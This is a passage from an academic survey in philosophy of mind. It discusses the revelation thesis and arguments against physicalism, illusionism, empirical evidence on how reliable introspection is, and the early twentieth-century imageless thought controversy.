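4. So physicalism is false.

Mary learns something that holds for anyone who sees red, not only from her own perspective, so her discovery is not a first-person fact of the kind List defends.

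Some physicalists have questioned whether Mary learns a fact. David Lewis thought she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. Earl Conee thought she only becomes acquainted with a property she already knew about. Other physicalists allow that she learns something but deny that she could have worked it out beforehand. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson himself no longer holds that Mary learns anything new about how things are.

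All these replies assume that seeing red does not show Mary what the experience fundamentally is. If it did, she could check whether the experience was physical. Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, therefore holds that the philosophical case against physicalism depends on whether revelation is true. If it is false, he thinks, it is up to science to find out the nature of experience.

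### What revelation claims

One can refer to a thing's essence without knowing what that essence is. In *Revelation and the Appearance/Reality Distinction*, Liu uses triangles as an example. Someone who knows that being triangular is having a closed shape with three sides knows what it is to be triangular. Someone who knows only that it is having whatever shape makes a thing a triangle does not. According to revelation, Ruth's knowledge of her ache can be like that of the person who knows that triangles are closed, three-sided shapes. On this view, she may understand what an ache is even if she lacks the words to say more than that it feels like *this*.

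Philosophers state stronger and weaker versions of the thesis. David Lewis thought it was part of ordinary thinking about the mind, but as a materialist he believed it was false. He said people assume that they know exactly what the qualities of their experiences are, in "an uncommonly demanding and literal sense". Liu, in *Phenomenal Experience and the Thesis of Revelation*, gives the example of someone who tastes Vegemite and may think she now knows exactly what that taste is. In the everyday sense, by contrast, people knew what water was long before they had any chemistry.

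Stoljar's *Lewis On Revelation* (2005) states the thesis more strictly, as the claim that whoever has an experience knows, or is in a position to know, every essential property of it. The qualification "in a position to know" is needed because animals such as goats presumably feel pain but cannot be expected to work out its metaphysics. Stoljar thinks the thesis combines two claims. The first is that having an experience gives a person an understanding of what it is, and the second is that anyone with this understanding can know everything essential to the experience. The first claim is modest, and a physicalist can accept it. Most of the controversy concerns the second, since people can understand what water is without knowing that it is H2O.

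Goff defines revelation in terms of the concept a person forms by attending to an experience. On his definition, quoted in Miranda-Quiroga's *¿Puede la revelación servir de punto de apoyo al antifisicismo?* (2025), the complete nature of the experience is apparent to her through this concept, and she knows with near certainty that she is having it. Goff calls such concepts transparent, unlike translucent concepts, which reveal only part of a thing's nature, and opaque ones, which reveal none of it.

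Cortesi (2023), in *The Thesis of Revelation in the Philosophy of Mind*, traces the transparency of these concepts to acquaintance, which he regards as a kind of knowledge distinct from knowledge of truths. He borrows an argument from Anna Giustina. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and they seem unable to learn what it is like from any description. In a hypothetical world where people could introspect but could not form judgements about what they found, someone who had felt pain would still seem to know something that a person born without the capacity did not.

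### The argument against physicalism

The argument from revelation, which goes back to Lewis, can be put like this:

1. By having an ache, Ruth is in a position to know its essence.
2. If physicalism is true, the essence of an ache is physical. Perhaps it is the firing of certain nerve fibres.
3. So if physicalism is true, Ruth is in a position to know, just by having the ache, that it is the firing of those fibres.
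4. She is in no such position.
5. So physicalism is false.

Hardly anyone disputes that Ruth cannot learn neuroscience by having a sore knee. The other claims are open to question.

Some physicalists say that physical facts ground the facts about aches, meaning that they explain them without causing them. These physicalists deny that an ache is identical to anything in the nervous system. For example, an event is a conference because people there are giving talks and asking questions, and anyone who knows what conferences and those activities are can work out that it is one. By the same reasoning, someone who knew the essences of both aches and brain processes should be able to work out that the brain processes make an ache. Nobody can do this at present, but that is a problem for physicalism only if we already know the essences of brain processes. Some philosophers think we don't, because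 physics describes only the structure of matter and what it does. Liu concedes that the argument is less straightforward against physicalists of this kind.

Another doubt is whether revelation would let someone know that an ache is physical, even if that is its nature. Trogdon argues in *Revelation and Physicalism* that it need not. Ruth's concept of an ache may disclose only part of what an ache is. Antoine Arnauld made a similar objection to Descartes, that someone could clearly grasp that a triangle has a right angle and still wrongly think that Pythagoras's theorem did not apply to it. Likewise, Ruth could grasp that aches essentially feel a certain way without grasping that they are essentially physical.

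Goff replies that if an ache is wholly physical, every part of its nature is physical, including any part that Ruth grasps. Trogdon answers that she could grasp something physical without recognising it as physical, just as someone can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does. This reply is fair, but it makes revelation a very weak claim. Suppose Bob's favourite property is being blue. Someone who thinks of blue only as Bob's favourite property has picked it out without learning anything about what blue is. If Ruth's concept of her ache is like that, her grasp of it is compatible with physicalism, but few defenders of revelation would say that the ache had revealed its nature.

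In Liu's stronger sense of revelation, Ruth knows a truth that defines the ache. The physicalist would then have to say that the ache has two definitions, one in terms of how it feels and another in terms of nerve fibres, and that neither can be derived from the other. Liu knows of no convincing example of such a pair. Physicists describe light both as a wave and as photons, but she suggests a complete physics may allow us to derive one description from the other. Physicalists could hope that a complete neuroscience will do the same for aches. But many of them deny that such a derivation is possible, because they think concepts of experience have no logical connections with physical concepts.

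Stoljar objects that the argument proves too much. If Ruth can know every essential truth about her ache, and she does not know that some condition C is enough to produce it, then C cannot be essentially connected with aches. This reasoning would work just as well if C were spiritual or functional, so it would refute nearly every theory of pain except one on which pain is basic and has no essential connection with anything else. Cortesi accepts that result, but most people will take it as a reason to weaken the revelation thesis.

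Cortesi's own version may avoid some of these objections, but it also weakens his case against physicalism. Nic Damnjanovic points out that someone could be completely acquainted with the taste of peaches without knowing any truths about its nature. Cortesi answers that acquaintance still discloses the essence of the taste. Even if it does, his argument against physicalism works only if Ruth notices that something is missing. If knowing an ache by acquaintance does not involve knowing truths about it, her failure to know that the ache is physical does not show that it isn't.

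One direct objection comes from Neels (2021), who argues in *Goff's Revelation Thesis and the Epistemology of Colour Discrimination* that if revelation were true, colour experiences that nobody could tell apart would have to be exactly alike. A familiar reason to doubt that they are is that a row of colour samples can change so gradually that nobody can tell any sample from its neighbour, although the two ends plainly differ. If neighbouring samples always produced exactly similar experiences, the samples at the two ends would too. A defender of revelation can reply that a sample may look slightly different depending on which neighbour one compares it with. The argument would then fail, because a sample would not always produce the same experience.

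Miranda-Quiroga objects that revelation, as Goff defines it, depends on concepts and judgements, and that people can misapply a concept or disagree about what they find. This is a good objection to near certainty, but it is less damaging to Liu's version, on which a person can know an experience's essence only if she attends to it and identifies it correctly. In *Introspection and Revelation*, Liu (2025) addresses the worry that introspection is too limited to provide such knowledge. But if people rarely meet Liu's conditions, revelation could be true and still tell them little about their experiences.

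### Two ways of thinking about one thing

Physicalists who reject revelation still have to explain why Mary seems to make a discovery and why an ache seems so unlike anything in a brain. Many appeal to the concepts we use to think about experience. Ruth can think of her ache as "this feeling", using a concept she acquired by having aches, or as activity in certain nerve fibres, using a concept from biology. She cannot infer from the concepts alone that they pick out the same thing. On this account, Mary already knew the fact about seeing red, but she could not think of it in the way people who have seen red can. When she sees red, she gains a new concept, not knowledge of something non-physical.

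Physicalists usually compare their view to the discovery that water is H2O. Saul Kripke argued that such comparisons fail for pain. People first identified heat by the sensation it causes, so they could have had the sensation without heat, or heat without the sensation. But nothing could feel like pain without being pain, so the painful feeling is not just a sign of pain, as the sensation of warmth is a sign of heat.

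Physicalists can agree and still deny that the feeling shows us what pain is. Brian McLaughlin holds that concepts of experience "simply name or demonstrate" it, much as one can point at an unfamiliar animal without knowing its species. Katalin Balog explains why we think otherwise. On her view, when we think of red in this way, we have something like the experience of red, and this gives us a false sense of "direct insight into the nature of the experience".

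Trogdon doubts that physicalists can do without revelation so easily. A promising explanation of why an ache and a brain state seem to be two things is that the concept "this feeling" presents the ache by something essential to it, while the biological concept does not. Physicalists then have to explain why concepts of experience work this way. Mathematical concepts do because mathematicians introduced them by definition, but nobody introduced the concept of an ache that way. The obvious answer is that aches by their nature feel a certain way, but these physicalists hoped to explain this kind of claim without assuming it. They can follow Balog and say that we only seem to grasp the essence of an ache, but they still need to explain why it seems so.

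### Why revelation seems obvious

Liu (2021), in *Revelation and the intuition of dualism*, suggests that revelation seems obvious because it is part of the ordinary idea of an experience. She notes that "I know what gold looks like, but I don't know what gold really is" sounds fine, whereas it sounds odd to claim to know how an itch feels but not "what the feeling of an itch really is". In an online survey with 121 responses, people rated such sentences from 1 (not strange) to 7 (very strange). The gold sentence averaged 2.98 and the itch sentence 5.69. A similar question averaged 2.20 when asked about a diamond and 5.11 when asked about the feeling of a toothache.

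Psychologists have found that even young children expect kinds of things to have hidden essences. Liu explains the survey results by proposing that we expect this of gold but not of feelings. The sentence about the itch therefore sounds like a contradiction, like saying that someone knows a triangle has three sides but doesn't know what a triangle is.

She thinks this also explains why dualism is so tempting. Someone who tacitly assumes that feelings have no hidden nature, and who finds nothing physical in an itch, will feel that the itch cannot be physical. That person may not notice having reasoned, just as a fluent reader of Russian does not notice applying rules about which letters make which sounds. Physicalists could still find dualism tempting after rejecting it, since changing one's theory does not automatically change one's ordinary way of thinking.

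The survey is weaker evidence than it appears from the figures. The instructions gave the sentence about the triangle as an example of something strange, which may have influenced the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because the sentence about gold contrasts a thing with its look, while the one about the itch contrasts a feeling with itself. "I know what gold looks like, but I don't know what the look of gold really is" also sounds rather odd. Liu could answer that it is odd for the same reason, if the look of gold is itself an experience.

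Stoljar doubts more broadly that people ordinarily believe in revelation. They may instead believe one of many similar principles, such as that whoever has an itch understands what an itch is. He also thinks that principles about essences are rarely obvious. In any case, Liu does not claim that revelation is true because it is part of ordinary thinking. A physicalist could accept her whole explanation as an account of how people come to believe in revelation mistakenly.

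### What revelation costs its friends

Goff, who believes in revelation, points out that it creates a problem about causes. Ruth's ache doesn't seem physical to her, but when she attends only to how it feels, it doesn't seem to have any power to cause things either:

1. If revelation is true and aches have causal powers by their very nature, introspection would disclose those powers.
2. Introspection discloses no such powers.
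3. So if revelation is true, aches have no causal powers by their very nature.
4. If aches have no causal powers by their very nature, they cause nothing.
5. So if revelation is true, aches cause nothing, and Ruth does not sit down because her knee hurts.

One way to avoid the problem is to say that aches get their effects from the laws of nature and not from what they are in themselves. Goff finds this unattractive because he thinks the nature of the basic things in the world determines what they can do.

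Hedda Hassel Mørch denies the second premise. She thinks people can tell from how pain feels that it makes whoever has it try to avoid it, unless something interferes. It is hard to conceive of pain that, by its own power, made someone pursue it. Goff says he can conceive of this. He thinks the idea sounds absurd because avoiding pain is rational, not because pain could have no other effect. He observes that nobody finds it absurd to imagine two people whose experiences of red and green are swapped, although colour experiences presumably have as much causal power as pains. Mørch's side could reply that the powers of colour experiences are harder to notice. But if revelation is true, introspection ought to disclose those powers, so it is hard to explain why people overlook them. A physicalist could also say that the physical nature of pain is hard to notice.

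Goff's own solution is that pain is one aspect of a larger property, which he calls pain+. Pain+ makes people try to avoid pain, partly through the feeling and partly through other aspects that introspection does not reach. Revelation does not require Ruth to know what her ache would do in combination with those other aspects. This is consistent, but Goff admits that it is not entirely satisfying, because we have no positive idea of what the other aspects are. According to Miranda-Quiroga, introspection leaves out some essential facts about an experience, including its causal powers, what grounds it, and some of its relations to other experiences. He concludes that revelation does not help the case against physicalism.

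Panpsychists who think that our experiences consist of countless tiny ones face a similar difficulty, and they must also explain how the tiny ones combine. When Ruth looks at the red train, she notices no tiny experiences, and the red seems smooth. In *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, Roelofs (2020) recognises that panpsychists cannot simply answer that things are not always what they seem, because physicalists could say the same.

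Roelofs distinguishes two senses in which something can seem a certain way. A white wall under red light still looks red however carefully one thinks about it. A speech that seems beautiful may seem merely sentimental on reflection, in which case one had misjudged it. Roelofs suggests that we can misjudge our experience as we misjudge the speech, though it cannot mislead us as the wall does. The tiny experiences that make up our experience are present to introspection only all together, so people easily take their sum to be smooth.

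Another part of the reply is that someone can know a thing's nature without knowing what makes it up. Someone who knew what squares are but had no idea what triangles are could not know that every square divides into triangles. Similarly, Ruth could know the nature of her experience of red without knowing that it consists of tiny experiences, because she does not know their natures. Panpsychists can still object to physicalism if science tells us the nature of physical processes, because knowing the natures of both the processes and the experience would then be enough to see how the processes make up the experience, if they do.

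This weaker form of revelation also avoids Stoljar's objection, since it no longer implies that Ruth knows about every condition that could produce her ache. But the case against physicalism then depends as much on a claim about physics as on what Ruth learns by having the ache. A physicalist who thinks that physics leaves out the nature of matter can give the same reply as Roelofs. The dispute would be about whether that nature involves experience, and Ruth could not settle it by attending to her ache.

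### Illusionism and the meta-problem

Illusionists go further than other physicalists in holding that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers usually conceive of it, only seems to exist. Keith Frankish, for example, accepts that people see trains and have sore knees, but denies that these states have the special felt qualities that Mary supposedly discovers. On this view, a theory of consciousness needs to explain why people are so sure that they have those qualities, not how a brain produces them.

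Derk Pereboom takes seriously the possibility that introspection misrepresents experience. On some theories of colour, the surface of a tomato reflects light in a certain way, and vision misrepresents it as having a simple, uniform redness. Introspection might similarly represent a brain state as having a felt quality that nothing has.

The obvious objection is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. A mirage involves no water, but it does involve the experience of seeming to see water. John Searle concluded that, for consciousness, "appearance is reality". Liu similarly finds Pereboom's comparison with colour implausible, because if introspection misrepresented an experience the way vision misrepresents a tomato's colour, there would have to be a second experience in which the first one appears.

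Illusionists can answer that "seems" need not refer to an experience. When the economy seems to be slowing down, people are just inclined to believe that it is. If consciousness seems to exist only in this sense, the seeming is not a second experience with a feel of its own. This answer is coherent, but to accept it Ruth must accept that her ache does not have the feel she is strongly inclined to believe it has. Most people will find this harder to believe than anything that revelation implies. Illusionists expect that reaction and try to explain it.

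In 2018 David Chalmers named the meta-problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why people judge that they are conscious and that consciousness is hard to explain. These judgements lead to speech and writing, so it should be possible to study their causes without knowing what consciousness is. In *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Liu (2020) considers one part of the problem, which is why people believe that having an experience reveals its nature. If this thesis, called revelation, were true, that would explain why people believe it. Liu also assesses whether a physicalist could explain the belief using Pereboom's hypothesis.

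A solution to the meta-problem might undermine the judgements it explained:

1. There is a correct explanation of people's judgements that they are conscious, and it does not depend on their being conscious.
2. If there is such an explanation, those judgements give them no good reason to believe that they are conscious.
3. So their judgements give them no good reason to believe it.

A fuel gauge that reads "full" however much fuel is in the tank gives the driver no reason to think the tank is full, even if it happens to be.

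Physicalists who believe in consciousness can deny the first premise. If an ache is a process in the nervous system, an explanation in terms of that process alone still includes the ache. Similarly, explaining a kettle's whistle entirely by the movements of molecules does not show that heat played no part. This reply is good if physicalism is true, but it does not show that the brain processes behind the judgements are the ones that constitute experience.

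Dualists have a harder time defending these judgements, at least if every physical event, including what people say about their aches, has a sufficient physical cause. Chalmers appeals to acquaintance. On his view, Ruth's reason to believe that she is in pain is the pain itself, whatever caused the belief. A creature with her brain and no experience would say all the same things, but it would be wrong and would lack her evidence. The illusionist will reply that the creature would claim just as confidently to be acquainted with its pain. That is true, but Ruth's evidence may still be better. A dreamer can be as sure as anyone that he is awake, but people who are awake have evidence that he lacks.

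The argument from the meta-problem is more damaging to revelation than to the belief that one is in pain. Ruth's belief that her knee hurts is about something she can attend to, whereas the belief that she can discover the pain's whole nature by attending to it is a theory. If people hold that theory because it is part of how they ordinarily conceive of feelings, as Liu argues, they would probably hold it even if feelings had a hidden physical nature.

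## How reliable introspection is

Having an experience may not reveal its nature, and Schwitzgebel (2007) doubts that people are even good judges of what it is like. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, he says he thinks most of us make large mistakes about the basic features of our current experience, even when we are calm and trying hard to get it right. His claim does not concern motives, character or the past.

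### Emotion, vision and thought

Schwitzgebel asks whether joy always feels the same, or is sometimes a thrill and sometimes a sense of expansion. He also asks whether it is located in the head or the chest, and whether it is anything more than a set of bodily sensations. Few people can answer these questions as easily as they could say how many wheels a car has. People can also be wrong about an emotion while they have it. Schwitzgebel's wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely considers this and finds no anger, but he thinks she is right, as she usually is, because she reads his face better than he introspects. The example is not decisive, since his face may show that he is angry without showing that he feels it.

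Vision offers a stronger case, which you can test with a playing card. You first estimate how much of the scene in front of you looks sharp at any one moment. Then, without looking at the card, you hold it at arm's length, out of sight to one side, and fix your eyes on a point straight ahead. Keeping your eyes still, you move the card slowly towards the centre until you can tell its colour, then its suit, then whether it is a jack or a queen. Most people are astonished that they have to bring it almost to the centre. The eye picks out fine detail only in a region a degree or two across at the centre of gaze, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length.

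The card trick, which Schwitzgebel takes from Daniel Dennett, tests eyesight rather than experience, because the brain might fill in the rest of the scene from memory and expectation so that it looked sharp anyway. He therefore suggests a second exercise, in which you let your eyes move normally over the cover of a book while you attend to how the parts you are not looking at appear. Most people who have tried this with him conclude that only a tiny area is ever clear, and that it darts about against a vague background. They had thought that a square foot of the desk was clear at once. He suspects that they looked at the stapler, then at the pen, found each clear, and concluded that both were clear together.

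Someone may insist that the whole desk looks sharp. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because it would mean that he and the people who agree with him reached a false conclusion by introspecting carefully.

His third case is thought. In 2002 a group of professional philosophers of mind spent a week of a summer seminar mainly on whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the mental images, silent words and emotions that go with it. They had plenty of their own thoughts to examine, but at the end seventeen said that thinking has such a feel and eight said that it does not.

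His argument from such cases runs roughly as follows:

1. Careful people who attend to their current experience give conflicting descriptions of its basic features.
2. They disagree about the experience and not merely about words.
3. Their experiences do not differ in ways that would make all the descriptions true.
4. So some of them are badly wrong about their own current experience.

The third premise is plausible because people's eyes, brains and behaviour are so alike. If one person saw clearly across a hundred degrees and another across two, an eye test should show the difference. Introspection might also change the experience, making each person's report true at the time, but then those who changed their minds about the desk must have been right both times, without noticing that their visual experience had shrunk in between.

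The second premise is less secure. Bayne's *Introspective Insecurity* suggests that the dispute about thought may be largely verbal, because philosophers disagree about whether to apply the term "phenomenal consciousness" beyond sensations and images. If so, the vote of seventeen to eight is poor evidence of error. The visual case is less open to this objection, since the people concerned say that they were mistaken, not that they had misunderstood a word.

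Schwitzgebel concludes that Descartes "had it quite backwards" when he held that we know our minds better than the world around us. He is sure of the stacks of paper on his desk and much less sure of his visual experience as he looks at them. When he eats a burrito, he knows that it contains cheese, and he suspects that he describes the taste as "cheesy" partly because he knows this. He thinks judgements about objects often guide judgements about experience, and that they should, because judgements about objects are safer. He also thinks people feel sure of their introspective judgements mainly because nobody can show that they are wrong.

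Schwitzgebel's comparison makes judgements about objects look more reliable than judgements about experience, partly because of the questions he chooses. It is easy to tell whether there is paper on the desk or whether one is having any visual experience, and hard to tell how many sheets are in the stack or how much of the visual field is clear. He would answer that the width of the clear area is as basic to visual experience as having drawers is to a desk, and that nobody who looks carefully at a desk is wrong about whether it has drawers.

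### Not knowing why one did something

Psychologists have produced more famous evidence that people know themselves poorly, but most of it concerns the causes of behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation give the reason that seems most plausible, much as an onlooker would, rather than finding the cause by looking inward.

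In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once on only about 13 per cent of these trials, and on no more than 26 per cent even counting everyone who seemed to have suspected something. Some gave reasons that could not have been their original ones, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

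Hall, Johansson and others later repeated the trick in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams, chose one, and then tasted what they thought was the same jam again while explaining their choice. The jars had a compartment at each end, which let the experimenters secretly give them the jam they had rejected. Shoppers detected no more than a third of these swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

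These results do not settle whether people know their current experience. Because the stockings were identical, a shopper who said that the last pair felt softer was wrong about the stockings, but that pair may well have felt softer to her. Her mistake was about what caused her choice, and people do not always feel the causes of their choices. To notice the swapped photograph, a participant had to compare it with a memory of a different face. The earrings may be what he liked about the woman he was now looking at. The jam study comes closer to testing knowledge of current experience, but a shopper who failed to notice the swap could have tasted the grapefruit and forgotten which jam she had preferred. The study would have shown an error about current experience only if shoppers had wrongly described the taste in their mouths.

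People are sometimes right about causes too. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) describes five studies in which participants made a series of choices, for example between homes to rent, and then reported how they had made them. The researchers used computer models to infer each person's process from their choices. Participants varied a good deal, but many described their own process very accurately. They did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, and better than observers who had information about the choices.

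The observers also did quite well, so some of the accuracy came from something other than introspection. Participants may also have relied on memories of earlier choices, or on beliefs such as "I would hate a small home", but the researchers doubt that this explains their whole advantage over the observers. The result is compatible with the stockings experiment, because someone choosing a home deliberately considers its size and price, whereas nobody at the stall would have thought of position as a reason. There may be many influences like position. For example, people tend to like things more once they are familiar, but typically do not report this influence. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes testing whether people could report it if they were trained to attend to their own mental processes.

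### What the errors leave intact

Some philosophers accept that people often misjudge their experience but deny that this refutes Descartes. In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Smithies argues that introspection never gives someone a good reason to believe something false, as perception does when a straight stick looks bent in water. On his view, Ruth's justification for believing that her knee aches is the ache itself, not an inner picture of it that might be inaccurate. She therefore has this justification if and only if she has the ache.

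A person may still fail to use the evidence her experience gives her. Smithies describes an initiation in which someone threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches your neck with an ice cube, so that you take the cold for a burn. Nobody would blame you for the mistake, but your experience gave you reason to believe that your neck felt cold. Smithies thinks that in all the errors Schwitzgebel describes, people likewise fail to respond to evidence that was not misleading.

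Smithies's view preserves a difference between knowing one's mind and knowing the world, but it gives little help in deciding which reports to believe. It implies that one side of the dispute about thought had justification and the other lacked it, though nobody could tell which. Smithies accepts this implication for an ideally rational person, and adds that ordinary people who cannot use their justification may do best to suspend judgement. His view also requires rejecting reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A reliabilist who accepts Schwitzgebel's examples will say that people in those cases have no justification.

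Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, instead attribute introspective errors to how we classify experiences. They distinguish attending to one's hunger from judging that one is hungry, which requires the concept of hunger and so requires classifying the experience with others. Someone who drinks from an Orangina can that contains chocolate milk may be too surprised to classify the taste, yet she is certainly aware of it. A patient whose anaesthetised tooth the dentist is drilling may think he feels a dull pain, then realise that it is only pressure, although the sensation has not changed. Giustina and Kriegel attribute the difficulty in both cases to classification. They challenge sceptics to find an error that comes from attending to an experience. The equivalent error is easy to find in vision, since people sometimes hallucinate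 a butterfly where there is nothing at all.

Giustina and Kriegel's challenge is hard to meet, but partly because attending to an experience without classifying it makes no claim that could be false. They answer that we can still ask how often attending is to blame when a judgement based on it is wrong. This is fair, but anyone who wants to know whether thinking has its own feel, or whether the mind has parts, needs a judgement. They also suggest that attending may be infallible, but acknowledge that this rests on a theory they do not defend in the paper, on which an experience feels the way it does because it represents itself as feeling that way.

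### Easy and hard judgements

Bayne objects to Schwitzgebel's generalising from a few cases to all introspection. Schwitzgebel admits that it is hard to be wrong about a severe pain, or about the colour of a bright red thing in plain view, but says that relying only on such cases "rigs the game". Bayne replies that relying only on the hard cases does the same.

He also reinterprets the card trick. While the card is slightly off centre, nobody claims to see it in sharp detail. What people say about their experience at that moment matches what they can make out. Their mistake is a general belief, formed over many separate glances, about how much they see clearly at once. We have reason to give up that belief only if we trust what people say about their experience of the card. This seems right, and it considerably narrows Schwitzgebel's conclusion about vision, but general beliefs about experience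 are often the ones that matter in philosophy.

Bayne explains why some judgements are safer than others with a distinction he developed with Maja Spener. When Ruth looks at a tomato and judges that she is having an experience of something red, she is also disposed to judge that there is something red in front of her. The second judgement supports the first like scaffolding. She has no such support when she merely imagines a tomato, and questions about mental images are among the hardest to answer. If you picture the front of your house, for example, it is difficult to say whether the edges of the image had any colour before you thought about them. Bayne adds that this may be partly because images change from moment to moment.

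The distinction is helpful, though it partly supports Schwitzgebel's view that knowledge of experience relies on knowledge of objects. It also doesn't explain why severe headaches are so easy to recognise, since the sufferer has no object in front of them to judge.

Spener defends a moderate scepticism in *Calibrating Introspection*. According to Bayne, she argues elsewhere that some everyday skills would fail if people judged their experiences badly. Someone adjusting a pair of binoculars has to tell when the view looks sharp, and someone ordering in a restaurant has to know what she feels like eating. If that is right, the reliability of introspection can be tested one kind of judgement at a time, by checking whether people succeed at the skill that depends on it. Schwitzgebel replies that it is unclear how many skills depend on introspection. Perhaps the person with the binoculars attends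 only to the bird she is watching, and turns the wheel until she can see its feathers.

### Strong and weak experiences

In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales offers an explanation that covers the headache. He borrows signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to perception. A radar operator must decide whether a blip comes from an aircraft or random noise, and makes more mistakes when the signal is weak. Morales proposes that an experience likewise produces an internal signal, which is usually stronger when the experience is more intense. The person judges that the experience is present if the signal exceeds some threshold.

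Suppose, for example, that when a patient has no toothache, the signal varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A mild toothache raises the average to 1 and a severe one raises it to 4. If he reports pain whenever the signal exceeds 1.5, he will detect over 99 per cent of severe toothaches but only 31 per cent of mild ones, and he will report pain 7 per cent of the time when he has none. Now suppose he knows from experience that dental pain never goes away this quickly, so he lowers his threshold to 0.5. He will detect 69 per cent of mild toothaches, but he will also report pain 31 per cent of the time when he has none. The lower threshold makes him more likely to report pain without improving his ability to tell a mild toothache from no toothache.

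The model explains why people are nearly always right about intense pains but not infallible, and it separates two sources of error that critics of introspection tend to treat as one. It can also explain why a patient under a powerful local anaesthetic might yelp before the dentist has touched him, since fear may have strengthened the signal or lowered the threshold. Many people will say instead that the fear caused a real pain, and the model gives no way to show that they are wrong. Morales offers the toothache cases as illustrations rather than data. To measure how often people miss a mild pain, an experimenter would need a way to tell that the pain was there without relying on the patient's report.

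Morales disagrees with Schwitzgebel about the edges of the visual field, and thinks experience there may be more vivid than the information from the eyes warrants. If so, the people who were astonished by the card were right about their experience and wrong only about their eyesight. But Bayne observes that they do not describe the card as looking sharp while it is off centre, which counts against this view.

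Research on mental imagery comes closer to an independent check. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) reviews studies of people who say that they have no mental images, a condition called aphantasia. Such people typically score below 20 out of 80 on a questionnaire about how vivid their images are. In one test, experimenters show a green grid to one eye and a red grid to the other, so that the viewer sees the two colours alternately. Most people who imagine a green grid beforehand are more likely to see green first. Keogh and Pearson found almost no such effect in people with aphantasia. In other studies, the pupils of people with aphantasia responded normally to real light but did not respond to imagined brightness as other people's do. Frightening stories also raised their skin conductance, a sign of fear, much less than other people's, but frightening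 pictures produced no such difference.

These findings are good evidence that people are not just making up their answers about imagery, as some critics had suspected. But people with low scores still take longer to compare two shapes the further they would have to rotate one in their minds, a result that psychologists have often attributed to imagery. Trying *not* to imagine a red apple also affects which colour people see first, which may mean that images can affect perception unconsciously. The studies also mostly compare people who report no images with everyone else, and someone can be right that she has images but wrong about how detailed they are.

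An older experiment shows that introspection can become much less accurate without the person noticing. In *Limits on Introspection*, participants estimated how long they took on each trial of a simple task, and their estimates closely followed their real response times. When an overlapping second task delayed their response, their estimates left out the delay entirely.

Introspection is most reliable for strong sensations that a person is attending to, and fairly reliable for large differences, such as that between having mental images and having none. It is less reliable for faint sensations, mixed emotions and the detail of images, and unreliable for influences on behaviour that nobody would think of as reasons. Whether thinking has a feel of its own is a particularly hard question, because people can't check their answer against anything in front of them, and a stronger feeling would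 not help if they disagree about what counts as one. The judgement that all of one's experiences form a single field is weak for a different reason, because it covers more than anyone is likely to attend to at once, as does the belief that the whole desk looks sharp.

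## Introspective reports as evidence in the science of consciousness

One person cannot easily tell by introspection whether thinking has a feel of its own. Early in the twentieth century, two psychological laboratories tried to answer a version of this question by experiment, and their failure to agree helped discredit introspection for decades.

### Thought without images

Oswald Külpe's laboratory in Würzburg and Edward Titchener's at Cornell both grew out of Wilhelm Wundt's in Leipzig, where the two men had been students. Wundt believed that people distort an experience by deliberately observing it, so he asked mostly for simple judgements, such as whether two lights looked equally bright, under conditions that an experimenter could repeat. He did not think this method could be used to study thinking, because no stimulus reliably produces a particular thought. Spener's *Introspecting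 in the Twentieth Century* describes how Külpe and Titchener abandoned these restrictions. They asked observers to describe complex experiences in detail just after having them.

Karl Bühler, a member of Külpe's group at Würzburg, read difficult aphorisms to observers, asked whether they had understood them, and then asked what had gone through their minds. The observers often said they had grasped the meaning without any image, inner word or bodily sensation. The group concluded that some conscious thoughts contain nothing sensory. Titchener believed that all experience consists of sensory elements, and his own observers found images or faint sensations, such as a slight muscular tension, where the Würzburg observers had found none. Titchener had an image even for the idea of meaning, which he saw as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark and soft.

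Each side could explain away the other's reports. Titchener could say that the Würzburg observers had overlooked faint sensations, or had let their theory influence their descriptions. The Würzburg group could answer that Titchener's observers found images because he had trained them to look for images, and that an image may accompany a thought without being the thought. Titchener had expected that more methodical observations, under varied conditions, would either bring two observers into agreement or show why they disagreed. But the only evidence of whether a faint image had been present was the observers' disputed descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some German psychologists responded by abandoning experiments on thinking, and studied people's values and motives instead. In America, the behaviourists rejected introspection altogether.

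The Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006) summarises the standard view that the imageless thought controversy shows introspection cannot produce stable results. *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy* disputes this, arguing that people in both laboratories described the same vague states of knowing or meaning something, and that the psychologists disagreed about whether further analysis would resolve these states into sensations. This is plausible, but the descriptions are hard to separate from the theories because Titchener trained his observers in that kind of analysis. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Schwitzgebel tried some exercises from Titchener's 1,600-page training manual. After practice, his descriptions mostly matched Titchener's, but he could not tell whether he had become more accurate or his experience had changed.

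Other experiments of the period produced much better agreement. In 1910 Max Wertheimer showed people two lights, one after the other, in different places. According to Feest (2014), in *Phenomenal Experiences, First-Person Methods, and the Artificiality of Experimental Data*, people saw the lights alternate when they were 200 milliseconds apart and flash together when they were 30 milliseconds apart. At about 60 milliseconds they saw a light move, or saw movement without a moving object. Anyone can repeat the experiment, and the reports vary with the timing.

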